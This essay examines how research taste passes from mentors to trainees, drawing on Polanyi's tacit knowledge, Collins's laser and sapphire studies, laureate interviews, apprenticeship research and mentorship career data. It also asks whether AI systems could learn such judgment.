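# How research taste passes through apprenticeship and whether AI assistants can carry it

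## What research taste is and why people say it is learned by apprenticeship

Research taste is the judgment a researcher uses to decide which problems, methods and results are worth pursuing or trusting, before anyone knows how the work will turn out. Scientists and mathematicians have long talked about it, and people who work on AI now talk about it often. Most of them say a beginner acquires it by doing real work for some years beside an experienced researcher, who sets tasks, corrects mistakes and lets the beginner watch them work. That arrangement is an apprenticeship, whatever titles the two people hold.

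Researchers use this judgment in four decisions that recur in almost any project and that no formula settles. They choose a problem, and then the next experiment or, in mathematics, the next line of attack. When a result comes back, they decide how far to believe it and whether some oddity in it deserves another week. They also decide when to stop.

Researchers define research taste differently. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah uses "taste" to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. Olah is a founder of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Neel Nanda, who works in the same field and has mentored many newcomers to it, uses the word much more broadly for all the intuitions and judgments that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions where no obvious method gives the answer. His definition includes spotting which anomaly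 matters and finding the one claim worth communicating in a set of messy findings. The broader definition makes it easier to see that a researcher may be good at designing experiments long before she is good at choosing problems, because she finds out about a badly designed experiment within hours or days but about a badly chosen problem perhaps only after a year.

In *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, Brett Wick describes taste in mathematics as a "learned, partly-tacit predictive model" of what will prove fruitful. He calls a direction fruitful if it generates more mathematics, connects different areas and lasts. On this account, a judgment of taste is a prediction about a direction's future value, so it can be wrong. Wick accepts that taste is partly personal, and admits that he finds some popular areas unlovely. But he thinks there is a more basic layer of taste on which judges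 should agree. For example, a definition is better if it brings together three phenomena that had looked unrelated, and this hardly depends on who is judging.

Part of judging a problem depends on who will work on it, so no general ranking of problems can capture it. Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, observed that a scientist has to find a problem neither too hard nor too easy *for him*, because one that is too easy wastes some of his abilities and one that is too hard wastes all of them. Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, is the source of most of what people now say about apprenticeship in science. If he is right, a mentor who recommends a problem needs to know the trainee as well as the field.

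### Skill, knowledge and fashion

A very able person can lack taste. In *Teaching the unteachable*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of AI, describes an apprentice named Marcello who was already better and much faster than him at mathematical proof. Marcello had competed at the national level, but in a competition someone else has already decided which problems matter. Yudkowsky told him that he could pedal just as well, "but I'm still doing ninety percent of the steering." Steering meant discarding one of Marcello's proofs because the important insight still seemed to be missing, then restating the problem from another angle. This is one man's account of one apprentice, but it shows technical ability without matching taste, and taste was what the teacher struggled to put into words.

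Research taste also differs from knowing the literature. Olah treats knowledge of a field as necessary for taste in it but not sufficient, since plenty of people know a field without having taste. The philosopher Zhenhua Yu, in *Tradition, Authority and Originality in a Post-critical Perspective*, draws on Harriet Zuckerman's study of Nobel laureates, many of whom had trained under other laureates. They widely agreed that their masters had given them something more valuable than specific knowledge, namely a standard of excellence and a sense for which problems were deep. Sometimes the apprentice had known more of the relevant literature than the master. These are the recollections of winners, so they leave out trainees who absorbed the same standards and won nothing.

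Fashion is the hardest of the three to separate from taste, because both come from the people around a researcher. Polanyi lists three standards by which scientists judge a contribution: its plausibility, its scientific value (a mixture of accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge and the interest of the subject) and its originality. The first two push researchers to conform, while the third rewards them for dissent. To illustrate plausibility, he describes simple experiments published in 1947 by Lord Rayleigh, a physicist of high standing, which seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up enormous energies when they struck a metal wire. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiment, but they did not believe it or think it worth repeating. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by dismissing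 it.

That shrug was an apparently good decision about a result, made without a stated reason. But at the time, a shrug based on good judgment looks the same as one based on a group's prejudice. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress work of real merit, and thought the risk worth taking. Wick, by contrast, thinks the highest form of taste is the confidence to reject a fashionable direction on a few well-chosen occasions. He trusts this part of his own taste most because no advisor gave it to him. This is in tension with the idea that taste comes from advisors, which Wick also believes. He says only that a mentor can permit such independence and model it.

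### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Polanyi explains why a learner might need years beside a master, and not just the master's book, by distinguishing tacit from explicit knowledge. Walter Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* describes explicit knowledge as what a person attends to consciously and can state in language, so that others can share it and reflect on it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), and his first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance by coordinating many small movements, even though she may have no idea how she does it, or a quite mistaken one.

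Polanyi explained this by saying that people know things in two ways at once. The cyclist attends to the ride while relying on the movements, and she would wobble if she turned her whole attention to them. Polanyi thought intellectual skills worked the same way. A textbook of diagnosis lists the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside under a teacher's guidance. Taxonomists who classify insects need many years of practice before they can place a new specimen. In both cases, the expert recognizes the disease or the insect from clues she could not fully list.

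The border between the two kinds of knowledge can move. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that this can help in training. He denied that a person could acquire the skill by learning the fragments, since she would still have to find the knack of putting them together. Instruction in words leaves a gap of the same sort, and the pupil has to close it by her own effort, discovering something the teacher was unable to say. (The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into kinds, according to what keeps it out of words.)

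Polanyi argued that because nobody can fully formulate the methods of scientific inquiry, they can be passed on only as an art is, from master to apprentice. In a passage that Gulick quotes, he wrote that a learner who watches and imitates a master absorbs the rules of the craft without noticing, even rules the master could not state. Yu quotes an earlier list of what a student can pick up, very little of which appears in print. The student sees how the master chooses problems and techniques, reacts to new clues and unforeseen difficulties, talks about other scientists' work, and keeps speculating about possibilities that will never come to anything.

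This philosophical argument is persuasive, but it relies heavily on examples from cycling and bedside medicine. It does not measure how much of a researcher's judgment is tacit, or show that what is tacit today must remain so. Yudkowsky gives gambling as a counterexample. Before probability theory, an experienced gambler might have sensed that some throws of the dice were likelier than others, but could have taught this only by watching over an apprentice's bets. Afterwards, anyone could learn to calculate the odds from a book, although part of the skill of poker is still tacit. Some of what researchers now call taste may also become teachable from books if someone develops a theory of it.

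### Why taste is hard to learn alone

A second argument for apprenticeship is that researchers learn taste slowly if they only test their own ideas. This argument would hold even if every researcher could describe her own judgment perfectly. Olah points out that a proper test of a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on her taste each year. At three ideas a year, a five-year doctorate yields fifteen outcomes, which is not many to learn something subtle from.

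The outcomes are also noisy. A good idea can fail because of a bug, and a poor one can look successful because the researcher compared it with a weak alternative. A researcher who sees only the failure cannot easily tell whether her judgment or her execution was to blame. Feedback on the choice of a whole research direction may take years, since the direction's value depends partly on what other people eventually build on it.

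Reading only partly fills the gap. *A model of research skill*, an essay that traces taste to having seen many ideas succeed or fail, recommends both running experiments and reading about other people's. Running experiments is slow and often expensive, while reading is quick but gives a biased sample, because researchers mostly publish what worked.

So learners use a mentor's judgment of an idea as a substitute for testing it. Olah's first suggested exercise is to write down a list of research ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each one from 1 to 10, and then discuss the disagreements. A mentor can rate twenty ideas in an afternoon, while testing them at three a year would take nearly seven years. Olah concedes that each rating is less valuable than a real test, but expects to get orders of magnitude more of them. Nanda advises trainees to make much the same tradeoff.

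The weakness of this trade is that the mentor's 7 out of 10 is also a judgment of taste, so a trainee who learns to predict it has, strictly speaking, only learned to predict the mentor. Some researchers think that listening to mentors does harm. In one of the replies Olah collected, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his errors came from heeding the criticism of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was what everybody had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere are less likely to give advice about it. The warning is fair, and it applies equally to laureates who credit their masters.

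### Alignment research and its missing ground truth

In physics or chemistry, a trainee can usually find out eventually from the outcome whether the mentor was right. This is less often possible in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not.

Some questions in alignment research have quick, clear answers, such as how often a given model breaks a given rule. But in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the field depends unusually heavily on "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. They contrast it with research on making models more capable, where a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. The equivalent signal for alignment would be whether a deployed model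 acts against its developers' intentions, but nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker and safer models, and then have to judge how much they can learn from these about the system they care about.

Baig, Joren and Benton note in *TASTE* that work on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future AI systems, with no established correct answer to check the research against. Evaluation then often depends on human judgment.

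When researchers cannot easily test their hypotheses, trainees depend more on their mentors but have less reason to trust them. Bowkis and colleagues describe a class of fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They include steering a body of research, which is close to what other people call taste. Physicists once believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up because experiment and a better theory forced them to. Where hypotheses are hard to test, such mistakes last longer, and a trainee can inherit one from her mentor without any evidence to correct it. In his public research diary, *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, Kwa judged the feedback available to junior safety researchers to be poor, although better than before experimental work in the field grew.

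### What a two-minute comment adds

The same journal contains a good example of taste on a small scale. Kwa was studying KataGo, a program that plays Go, to learn how it plans. In early training runs, a remarkably sparse mask, a pattern that switches parts of the network on or off, made the program play almost the worst possible move by its own estimate of the position. Perhaps this small intervention had turned its planning toward the opposite goal.

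Suppose a hypothetical trainee in Kwa's place is considering three experiments. She could repeat the run on a larger network, try for an even sparser mask, or trace what the network computes under the mask, hoping to find the planning. Each would take about a week and look respectable in a paper. Her mentor, also hypothetical, says, "Which moves is it playing? Look at twenty positions first. If it always goes in the corner, there's no planning there to study, so ban the edge of the board and train it again. If the moves vary, do the tracing. The other two experiments will only give you the same number again."

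In the real case, Kwa became suspicious himself and looked at the moves. The network was just playing in the top left or bottom left corner. He had worked for about fourteen days by then and wished he had checked earlier, but he could still continue the project by retraining the network with those moves forbidden.

The trainee could have learned from papers how to run any of her three experiments, but not that all three rested on one unexamined assumption, or that she would learn nothing from two of them whatever the results. Later readers would not have learned much from this episode either. If the mentor had caught the problem on the first day, the published version might have contained half a sentence about excluding moves near the edge. The advice to look at raw outputs is widely published, and the trainee may well have read it, but she did not see that this was the time to follow it,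 much as Polanyi's medical student knows the symptoms but cannot yet see the disease in the patient.

After forty such comments, she may start asking about the corner before her mentor does. People who say that taste passes by apprenticeship believe this happens, and that she has then learned something more general than forty tips. They could be mistaken about the cause. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that eminent scientists attract students who would have done well anyway, and that a famous mentor's name brings students opportunities. This leaves open what, if anything, passes from one person to another.

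The other question is whether an AI can acquire research taste and teach trainees what they would have learned from human mentors. Chess offers an encouraging precedent. Wick recounts that the program AlphaZero revived a class of sacrifices that strong players had long dismissed as unsound, and that leading players studied its games and revised their own judgment. But AlphaZero learned from millions of games against itself, each with an indisputable result. Research has nothing comparable, alignment research least of all, so an AI may have to learn taste from the people who have so far taught it to trainees.

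## How unwritten knowledge moves between researchers

The clearest evidence on how researchers pass on unwritten knowledge comes from laboratories that tried to copy each other's apparatus. An observer can tell whether a laboratory has the knowledge it needs by whether its copied laser produces a beam, and can then trace how the laboratory got that knowledge. There is no such test for research taste, but some of what these laboratories learned from one another was the kind of judgment that mentors are supposed to pass on.

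Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the TEA laser, a new gas laser, spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to laboratories in Britain. It ran at atmospheric pressure, where earlier designs had failed because the current jumped through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of it, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later the North American scientists they had learned from.

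Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. One visit was often not enough, and they telephoned or went back after failing on their own. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser himself, and both failed.

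In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes one thing a visit could teach. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor. The circuit diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the length of the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode mattered. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, but then the lead was too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had seen a working model would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

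Contact between laboratories could also show which details did not matter. For one design, the source laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins thought that not knowing this had wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

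Scientists could have put some of this in a letter. The British universities saw each other as competitors, and scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. So the failure of written instructions does not prove that the knowledge could not be written down. Collins also acknowledged that his case suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and its skills were visible in the hardware. He did not rule out that a laboratory could succeed by following a published article. A far more detailed one had recently appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to follow it. Its members first phoned the authors, then decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

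### What a Russian visitor brought to Glasgow

For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire had a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million at room temperature. Q measures how slowly an object's vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. But until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million in sapphire, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figure. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) studied how a group in Glasgow confirmed such high values.

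To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the ringing fades. Leftover air and friction in the thread or its clamp drain energy, so most mistakes make Q look too low.

In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Nobody measured a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it but never measured a Q much above 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after another week of work they measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar value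 from a crystal grown in America.

The Glasgow group had learned a great deal by watching Checkhov. He hung the crystal on the shortest thread he could, while they had used long ones like those planned for the detectors. He pumped air out of the chamber for half as long as they had, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for exploratory runs. He used fine Chinese silk instead of piano wire, and sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, though some of the Glasgow physicists didn't have the right skin for this. He could show them the right amount of grease, but neither he nor they could describe it in words.

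The group's leader thought they had mainly learned patience. In the past, they would have been tempted to accept a Q that stayed the same through a morning's runs. Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a figure. Deciding when to trust a result and when to stop is part of research taste, and the group learned to do it by sitting beside him.

The change of crystal makes it hard to say how much of the final success came from better technique. But a member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, which suggests he had learned a skill he could use elsewhere. An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, so personal contact was probably not the only route.

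The Glasgow physicists also came to trust the Russians' reported values after only a few days in Moscow, before they had seen a single high reading, because they saw how carefully the Russians worked. Collins thinks this trust made them redouble their efforts. Their trust was justified in this case, but the same kind of contact could lead people to trust a careful expert who is mistaken.

Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, identifies a related tension in Collins's work. In writing about tacit knowledge, Collins assumes there is a fact about whether someone has acquired a skill. But he also argues that when an experiment is disputed, scientists cannot decide who did it properly without first agreeing on the right result, which is what they dispute. The laser and sapphire studies avoid this circularity because everyone agreed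 what success would look like, but alignment researchers often have no such agreement.

### Which unwritten knowledge could reach a model trained on text

Whether an AI could learn any of this from text depends on why nobody has written it down. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge stays unwritten because people keep secrets, journals lack space, or an expert does not know which of a hundred details the learner is missing. Any particular item could be put into words once somebody saw the need. Most of what Checkhov showed the Glasgow group seems to be of this kind, including the short thread and the rougher vacuum. Even the patience an experiment requires can partly be put into words. Collins suggests that experimenters should publish how hard a result was to get, for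 example that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample still takes around seven. A model trained on text could learn all such knowledge as soon as people recorded it. The mentor's advice to the hypothetical trainee studying KataGo is also relational knowledge, since it consisted of a few plain sentences.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Polanyi worked out that, to stay upright on a bicycle at a given angle of imbalance, the rider should steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. This rule can be written down, but no cyclist can calculate fast enough to use it, so she has to practise. A machine with the right sensors and motors can apply the formula directly. A model trained only on text could learn the formula but would need such equipment to ride, or to judge a band of grease on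 a crystal by eye. Lacking that equipment is a serious limit in laboratory science but a much smaller one in research done entirely on computers.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals have it only by taking part in the community's life. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that Collins regards individuals as parasites that feed on society's knowledge. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which requires a sense of what other road users expect, and this varies by city. Similarly, a researcher needs a sense of which questions people in her field consider important. Collins believes that nobody knows how to write such knowledge down, because applying any rule to a new case takes understanding that the rule does not contain. He had already argued in the laser paper that a list of every past use of the letter *x* in algebra would be no guide to its future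 use.

Language models test that argument fairly directly, and they count against it. They learned from a vast number of past uses, and they use *x* correctly in algebra that nobody has written before. In the sapphire paper, Collins gave forming acceptable sentences in one's native language as an example of an ability that passes only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Models can now do this too, after training that consists largely of imitating text. So a machine may be able to learn a rule that people can't state, if they have left enough examples of following it.

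Scott Young, who writes about learning, thinks taste is hard for language models because their training text leaves out expert judgment that can't be put into words. This claim seems too strong for judgment that shows in what people wrote, such as which problems they took up after reading a paper. It is more convincing for reactions and discarded ideas that were never written down. Researchers have begun training models on the written record to find out how much taste it preserves.

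Taber classifies the craft knowledge that delays transfers between laboratories as collective. But in the sapphire paper, Collins found that no language-like knowledge had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of science. This may explain why a few weeks together were enough for them. A new doctoral student still has to acquire that background along with everything else.

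### What Nobel laureates remember

Much of what people believe about that longer process comes from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), she tracked the careers of the Americans who won Nobel prizes between 1907 and 1972, and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. Of 92 American laureates, 48 had worked as students or junior colleagues under someone who had won a Nobel prize or later did. Laureates credited their masters with their standards and their sense for problems. One, quoted in Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science*, which draws on the same interviews, remembered that his chief had led him to look for important things instead of working on endless detail.

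Dörfler and Eden (2019) later interviewed 19 laureates in fields from economics to theoretical physics and also found that the relationship between master and apprentice was a recurring theme.

Recollections like these leave out the pupils who won no prizes, and so do family trees of prizewinners. In an interview for Web of Stories, a laureate who had trained under the biochemist Hugo Theorell described one such tree in Justus von Liebig's old laboratory in Giessen. The tree goes back to Liebig, who died before the prizes existed. It cannot show how often a great teacher failed to produce a great scientist.

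Scientists may also forget or misjudge who influenced them. In the laser paper, Collins objected to asking scientists where their tacit knowledge came from, since they may be quite unaware of an important source. He cites a theoretical physicist who said that many people forget within six months who gave them an idea. They are probably no better at remembering who gradually changed what they find interesting. A master's fame may also affect what they remember. Merton notes that the laureates spoke with pride of having worked with Enrico Fermi or Niels Bohr. The laureates told Zuckerman that eminent scientists receive too much of the credit for joint work, and they may have given their own masters too much credit as well.

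The interviews are therefore better evidence of what laureates value than of how they came by it. The figure of 48 out of 92 is also ambiguous, because Zuckerman found that masters and apprentices had selected each other. (Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, in *Social stratification in science*, ask whether this mutual selection was peculiar to the United States.)

### How beginners learn from real work

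Laureates say that they learned by working with someone, but they say little about the steps. Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, in *Situated Learning* (1991), looked for these steps in studies of midwives in Yucatán, tailors in Liberia, navy quartermasters, supermarket butchers and members of Alcoholics Anonymous. They found that most of the learning happened with little formal teaching. Members of a group accept a newcomer as a future colleague and give her small but real tasks at the edge of the work, where mistakes do little harm. As she becomes more competent, she takes on more central tasks. Lave and Wenger call this "legitimate peripheral participation".

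The Liberian tailors' apprentices began by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then learned to sew the pieces together, and only after that to cut the cloth. This reverses the order in which a tailor makes a garment, because an apprentice can unpick a crooked hem, but a bad cut ruins the cloth. By the time he was allowed to cut, he had handled many finished garments and knew how the pieces had to fit.

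In a research group, the equivalent of hemming might be rerunning an old experiment or cleaning a dataset. Choosing the problem is like cutting the cloth, and it comes last because a mistake there can waste a year. While doing the earlier tasks, the beginner sees how senior people respond to each result. Young guesses that students in elite laboratories absorb their adviser's emotional reactions to ideas and experiments, even if the adviser never explains them. If so, a trainee who read only the finished papers would miss those reactions.

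Taking part does not help learners who cannot see experienced people do the work. Some of the apprentice butchers worked at a meat-wrapping machine, where they could not see the experienced butchers cutting meat, so they became good at wrapping rather than cutting. A trainee who receives tasks by message and sends back completed plots may be in much the same position.

Lave and Wenger's account has a limitation when applied to research, because nothing in the process they describe separates good judgment from local custom. Competent tailors largely agree on what a good pair of trousers is, and their apprentices aim to become like them. But a researcher who becomes just like her group will share its blind spots.

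Research also differs from tailoring in that an apprentice can't see the most important part of the work, such as a mathematician's decision to abandon a proof. The educational researchers Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed "cognitive apprenticeship" (1989) as a solution. The expert first models the task by thinking aloud as she does it, including the false starts. She then coaches the learner as he tries it, giving hints and whatever other support he needs, and withdraws that support as he improves. The learner also explains his reasoning, compares it with hers, and eventually sets problems for himself.

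The mathematician Alan Schoenfeld invited his students to bring difficult problems to class and tried to solve them on the spot. The students saw him follow unpromising ideas and then drop them, which a textbook solution would not have shown. A research mentor could do something similar by thinking aloud while she chooses among three experiments. The following week, she could ask the trainee to choose and to give his reasons before hearing hers.

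The evidence for the method comes mostly from school subjects. In a small pilot by Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown, poor readers took turns with a teacher at questioning and summarising a text, and their comprehension scores rose from about 15% to 85% in about twenty sessions. But a reading test has known answers and takes minutes, while a choice of research problem has no answer key and takes much longer to assess. The method also relies on what an expert can say aloud, so it will work best for relational knowledge and worst for habits the expert has never noticed.

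### What disappears when a generation leaves

If some knowledge passes only between people who work together, a field could lose it by failing to train successors. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at Edinburgh, explored this possibility by interviewing American nuclear weapons designers. Their study is a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

By the 1980s the designers had well-established physics, the fastest computers in the world and simulation programs of up to a million lines. Yet they insisted that the programs were approximations, and called a prediction of a bomb's power "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent. They relied on judgment to decide which parts of a program to trust, or whether a scratch on a component mattered. Newcomers developed this judgment by working with senior designers, who reviewed their proposals. The interviewees thought a newcomer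 took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One of them had tried to put everything into a classified textbook, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". At the end of the 1980s, by one estimate, the country had only about fifty good designers.

Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), conclude that nuclear weapons could to some extent be "uninvented". If the designers died without successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost, and anyone who wanted it back would have to repeat something like the original invention. An older designer described a milder loss during the voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958. Some senior staff left. The young people who remained still had the programs but had fewer colleagues who knew when to doubt them, and they "really believe[d]" their calculations.

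The history of the atomic bomb partly supports the argument. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and still took five years to build its own.

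MacKenzie and Spinardi raise most of the objections themselves. The designers had an interest in stressing their own judgment, because many opposed a ban on testing and a ban would be easier to defend if computers were enough. But those who favoured a ban did not deny that judgment mattered. The designers had also worked mainly on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error, while the physics of a cruder bomb is more forgiving. The years each country took to build a bomb are a poor measure of lost know-how, since all of them also had to produce the plutonium or uranium. They may have lacked ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering rather than unwritten know-how.

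The most damaging objection is that the Soviet Union, France and China all built working bombs without extensive contact with experienced designers, and their first tests seem to have succeeded. Able people with enough money can evidently rebuild lost tacit knowledge if they know the task is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that after a break between generations, the next one has to work out again much of what the last one knew.

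In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported on delays in refurbishing a warhead that contained a material code-named Fogbank. The nuclear agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. According to an account that Los Alamos published the same year, engineers recreated the old process but got a faulty product. They eventually found that Fogbank needed an impurity that had been present in the original ingredients but that modern purification removed. The original workers had apparently never known that the impurity was necessary.

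## What trainees share with their mentors in career data

Large records of who trained whom include many of the trainees missing from laureates' recollections, as well as mentors who never became famous. Researchers can join these records to publication data to compare the later careers of thousands of trainees and look for ways they resemble their mentors. They cannot observe anyone's judgment in these data, so they must infer what a mentor passed on from counts of papers, citations, prizes, jobs and later trainees.

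### How researchers join family trees to publications

Three sources supply most of the academic family trees. The Mathematics Genealogy Project records doctoral advisors and students in mathematics and related fields, and its staff review every change. The Academic Family Tree started with neuroscience in 2005 and now covers dozens of disciplines. It also records postdoctoral training, but it relies on volunteers to add and correct entries. ProQuest holds mainly American dissertations, from which researchers can extract the advisor's name.

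These sources list few publications or none, so researchers have to find each person's papers elsewhere. Ke, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *A dataset of mentorship in bioscience with semantic and demographic estimations*, matched researchers in the Academic Family Tree, which records 743,176 mentoring relationships, to their papers in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large index. Searching by name alone would mix up people who share a name, so they first looked for papers that a mentor and trainee had written together, since an unrelated pair of co-authors is unlikely to have the same two names. This identified 353,377 people. For the rest, they searched by name and institution, which identified another 141,078 and brought the total to 63.8% of the researchers in the tree.

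The unmatched third probably includes many people who left research before publishing much. Ke and colleagues also warn that researchers listed on a volunteer site may not be typical. The trees mostly record formal relationships, so they may omit informal mentors, such as a senior postdoc who taught a student which of her results to distrust.

The simplest use of the joined data is to compare how often other scientists cite a mentor and a trainee. Sun, Caccioli and colleagues (2024) did this for 245,506 pairs in 22 disciplines in *The academic Great Gatsby Curve*. They ranked mentors by citations to their papers from the five years before the mentorship ended, and trainees by citations to their papers from the five years after. Most trainees ranked in the same fifth as their mentor or a neighbouring one, and the correlation grew stronger between 2000 and 2013. It was stronger for graduate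 students than for postdocs, and stronger in philosophy than in microbiology. Taste could produce such a correlation, but so could a mentor's reputation and contacts. Sun and colleagues add that successful mentors and promising trainees choose each other, so their ranks would be correlated even if the mentors taught nothing.

### The students of future prizewinners

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) tried to get closer to what a mentor teaches. It followed 37,157 mentors and trainees in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017. Because strong mentors attract strong students, Ma and colleagues grouped mentors who were similar on eleven attributes. The members of a group had the same discipline and gender, had started publishing within five years of each other, and had similar topics, universities,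 journals, output, citation records, and numbers of students and co-authors. Ma and colleagues compared the figures that changed over time year by year, up to the year one member won a scientific prize. Until then, the future winner's record looked no different from the others'.

Of the winner's trainees, they counted only those who had graduated before the prize, because better students apply to work with a prizewinner and the prize may improve other people's opinion of anyone who has just left the laboratory. A stricter version kept only trainees who had graduated at least ten years before the prize, when hardly anyone could have guessed who would win it. The restriction still leaves the kind of apprenticeship that Zuckerman's laureates described, since they had generally worked with their famous masters before either won a Nobel prize, according to *Identification of successful mentoring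 communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*.

The future winners' trainees did much better than the matched mentors' trainees, but the gap shrank when Ma and colleagues compared trainees within matched groups and adjusted for other differences between them. A "superstar" in the table is someone who won a prize, joined the US National Academy of Sciences and was in the top quarter of their field by citations. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

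| Trainee's later success | Unadjusted advantage | Adjusted advantage | Range for the adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a scientific prize | 5.2 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Elected to the National Academy | 4.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Becomes a superstar | 5.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The adjusted figures are ratios of odds, which for rare events like these are close to ratios of probability. Only the result for prizes clearly shows an advantage. It also accounts for most of the result for the Academy, because prizes help people get elected. The unadjusted figures are more widely quoted. Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), an article from Uzzi's business school, reports that these trainees were "almost six times" more likely to become superstars. However, the adjusted figures may be somewhat too low, because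 the adjustment holds constant how often other scientists cited the trainee and whether she had a prizewinning co-author, and a good mentor may have helped with both.

Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to a "hidden capability" of the future winners, meaning skill in doing and communicating prizewinning research. They reason by elimination. The mentors had equivalent records, and their trainees seemed equally promising, since they got first jobs at similarly ranked universities and later advised similar numbers of students. A sample of IQ scores from Mensa showed no difference either. The future winners must have been able to do prizewinning work before they won, so perhaps their trainees learned this ability from them. Ma and colleagues suggest that this capability consists of tacit knowledge, such as how to select problems and frame questions. Roberta Sinatra, who studies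 social systems using large datasets, found this convincing and told Chemistry World that "there is a hidden know-how that passes from mentor to protégé."

Nobody observed this know-how, and the term covers whatever distinguished the future winners beyond the eleven attributes. That could be their judgment about problems, but it could also be a talent for writing, or a reputation among insiders that brought them better students than their publication record would suggest.

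The timing of the trainees' success is more suggestive. For about ten years after graduating, the future winners' trainees averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the other group. They then overtook the other group. In Kellogg Insight, Uzzi explains that uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while scientists take longer to see the value of more controversial ideas. If so, these trainees had learned to choose problems whose value was recognized late, which is close to what people mean by taste. But some of the mentors must have won their prizes at about the time their trainees' careers took off, and the prizes may have drawn attention to the trainees' work.

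### When in a mentor's career the training happens

If taste grows with experience, a mentor should have more to pass on at sixty than at thirty-five. Her later trainees should then do better than her earlier ones, provided she teaches both groups equally well.

In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) found the reverse among mathematicians. They studied 7,259 people who graduated between 1900 and 1960, and measured their success by how many trainees they went on to have. This measure is unusual, but it correlated strongly with the number of papers a mathematician published, and members of the National Academy had far more trainees than others.

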